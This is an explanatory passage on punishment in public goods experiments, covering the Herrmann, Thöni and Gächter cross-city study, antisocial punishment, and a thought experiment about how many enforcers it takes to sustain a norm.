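Most early experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. The table shows the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities.

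| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Students in every city punished free riders to a fairly similar extent. But in some cities they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and most common in Muscat and Athens, and people contributed less in cities where it was more common. Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than those in Boston when nobody could punish.

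Revenge probably explains some of the antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was a generous player, and people who had just been punished did more antisocial punishing in the next round. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people are more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the police and courts work less well. This pattern fits Kant's view that good institutions come before good morals and the opposite view equally well. The comparison between countries is also limited because students from one university can't represent a whole country.

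Punishment can also support a harmful rule. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), players contributed more when they could punish each other, even though contributing made the whole group poorer.

### How many people have to care?

A few people who care may be enough, if they have the power to punish and others know that they will use it. Suppose that Ann comes to hate theft, and that Ben and Cal know she will always do her duty. Cal serves just before her, so he will lose $100 if he neglects his duty. Ben realizes this and expects Cal to dock his pay if he doesn't do his duty either. One constable who cares has removed the equilibrium in which nobody enforces the law. But one constable can also undermine enforcement. If Ben is too rich to mind losing $100 and everyone knows he will never do his duty, Ann has nothing to fear from him, and then Cal has nothing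 to fear from Ann. A real police force would do better with several people checking each officer.

The token game gives a similar result. A free rider gains 12 tokens by keeping all of his, so a punishment of five points, which takes 15 tokens from him, leaves him worse off than if he had contributed. One determined player could threaten three selfish ones with this punishment. If they believe him, everyone contributes, and he ends up with 32 tokens without having to punish anybody. If they don't, he earns eight tokens from his own contribution and has to spend 15 on punishing them. Fehr and Fischbacher cite a proof that a minority of people who punish unfairness can make a selfish majority cooperate when they can punish individuals directly. When they can't, a small selfish minority can end cooperation altogether.

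Real groups are usually more promising than a group of one determined player and three selfish ones. In a 2001 experiment that Gächter describes, about half of the participants were willing to contribute if others did, and about 30% were free riders whatever the others did. The people willing to contribute don't need much policing once they believe that somebody is dealing with the free riders.

None of this gives a fixed number, because the number depends on what punishing costs, who has the power to punish, and how many people retaliate. Punishers also have to agree roughly on who deserves punishment, which the students in Athens apparently did not. Kant's devils might agree on this without caring about any victim, but they could just as easily agree on something else. Ann, Ben and Cal could take a monthly payment from the thieves and dock $100 from any colleague who made an arrest. That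 arrangement would be as stable as the honest one, which only someone who minded theft or feared being the next victim would have a reason to prefer.
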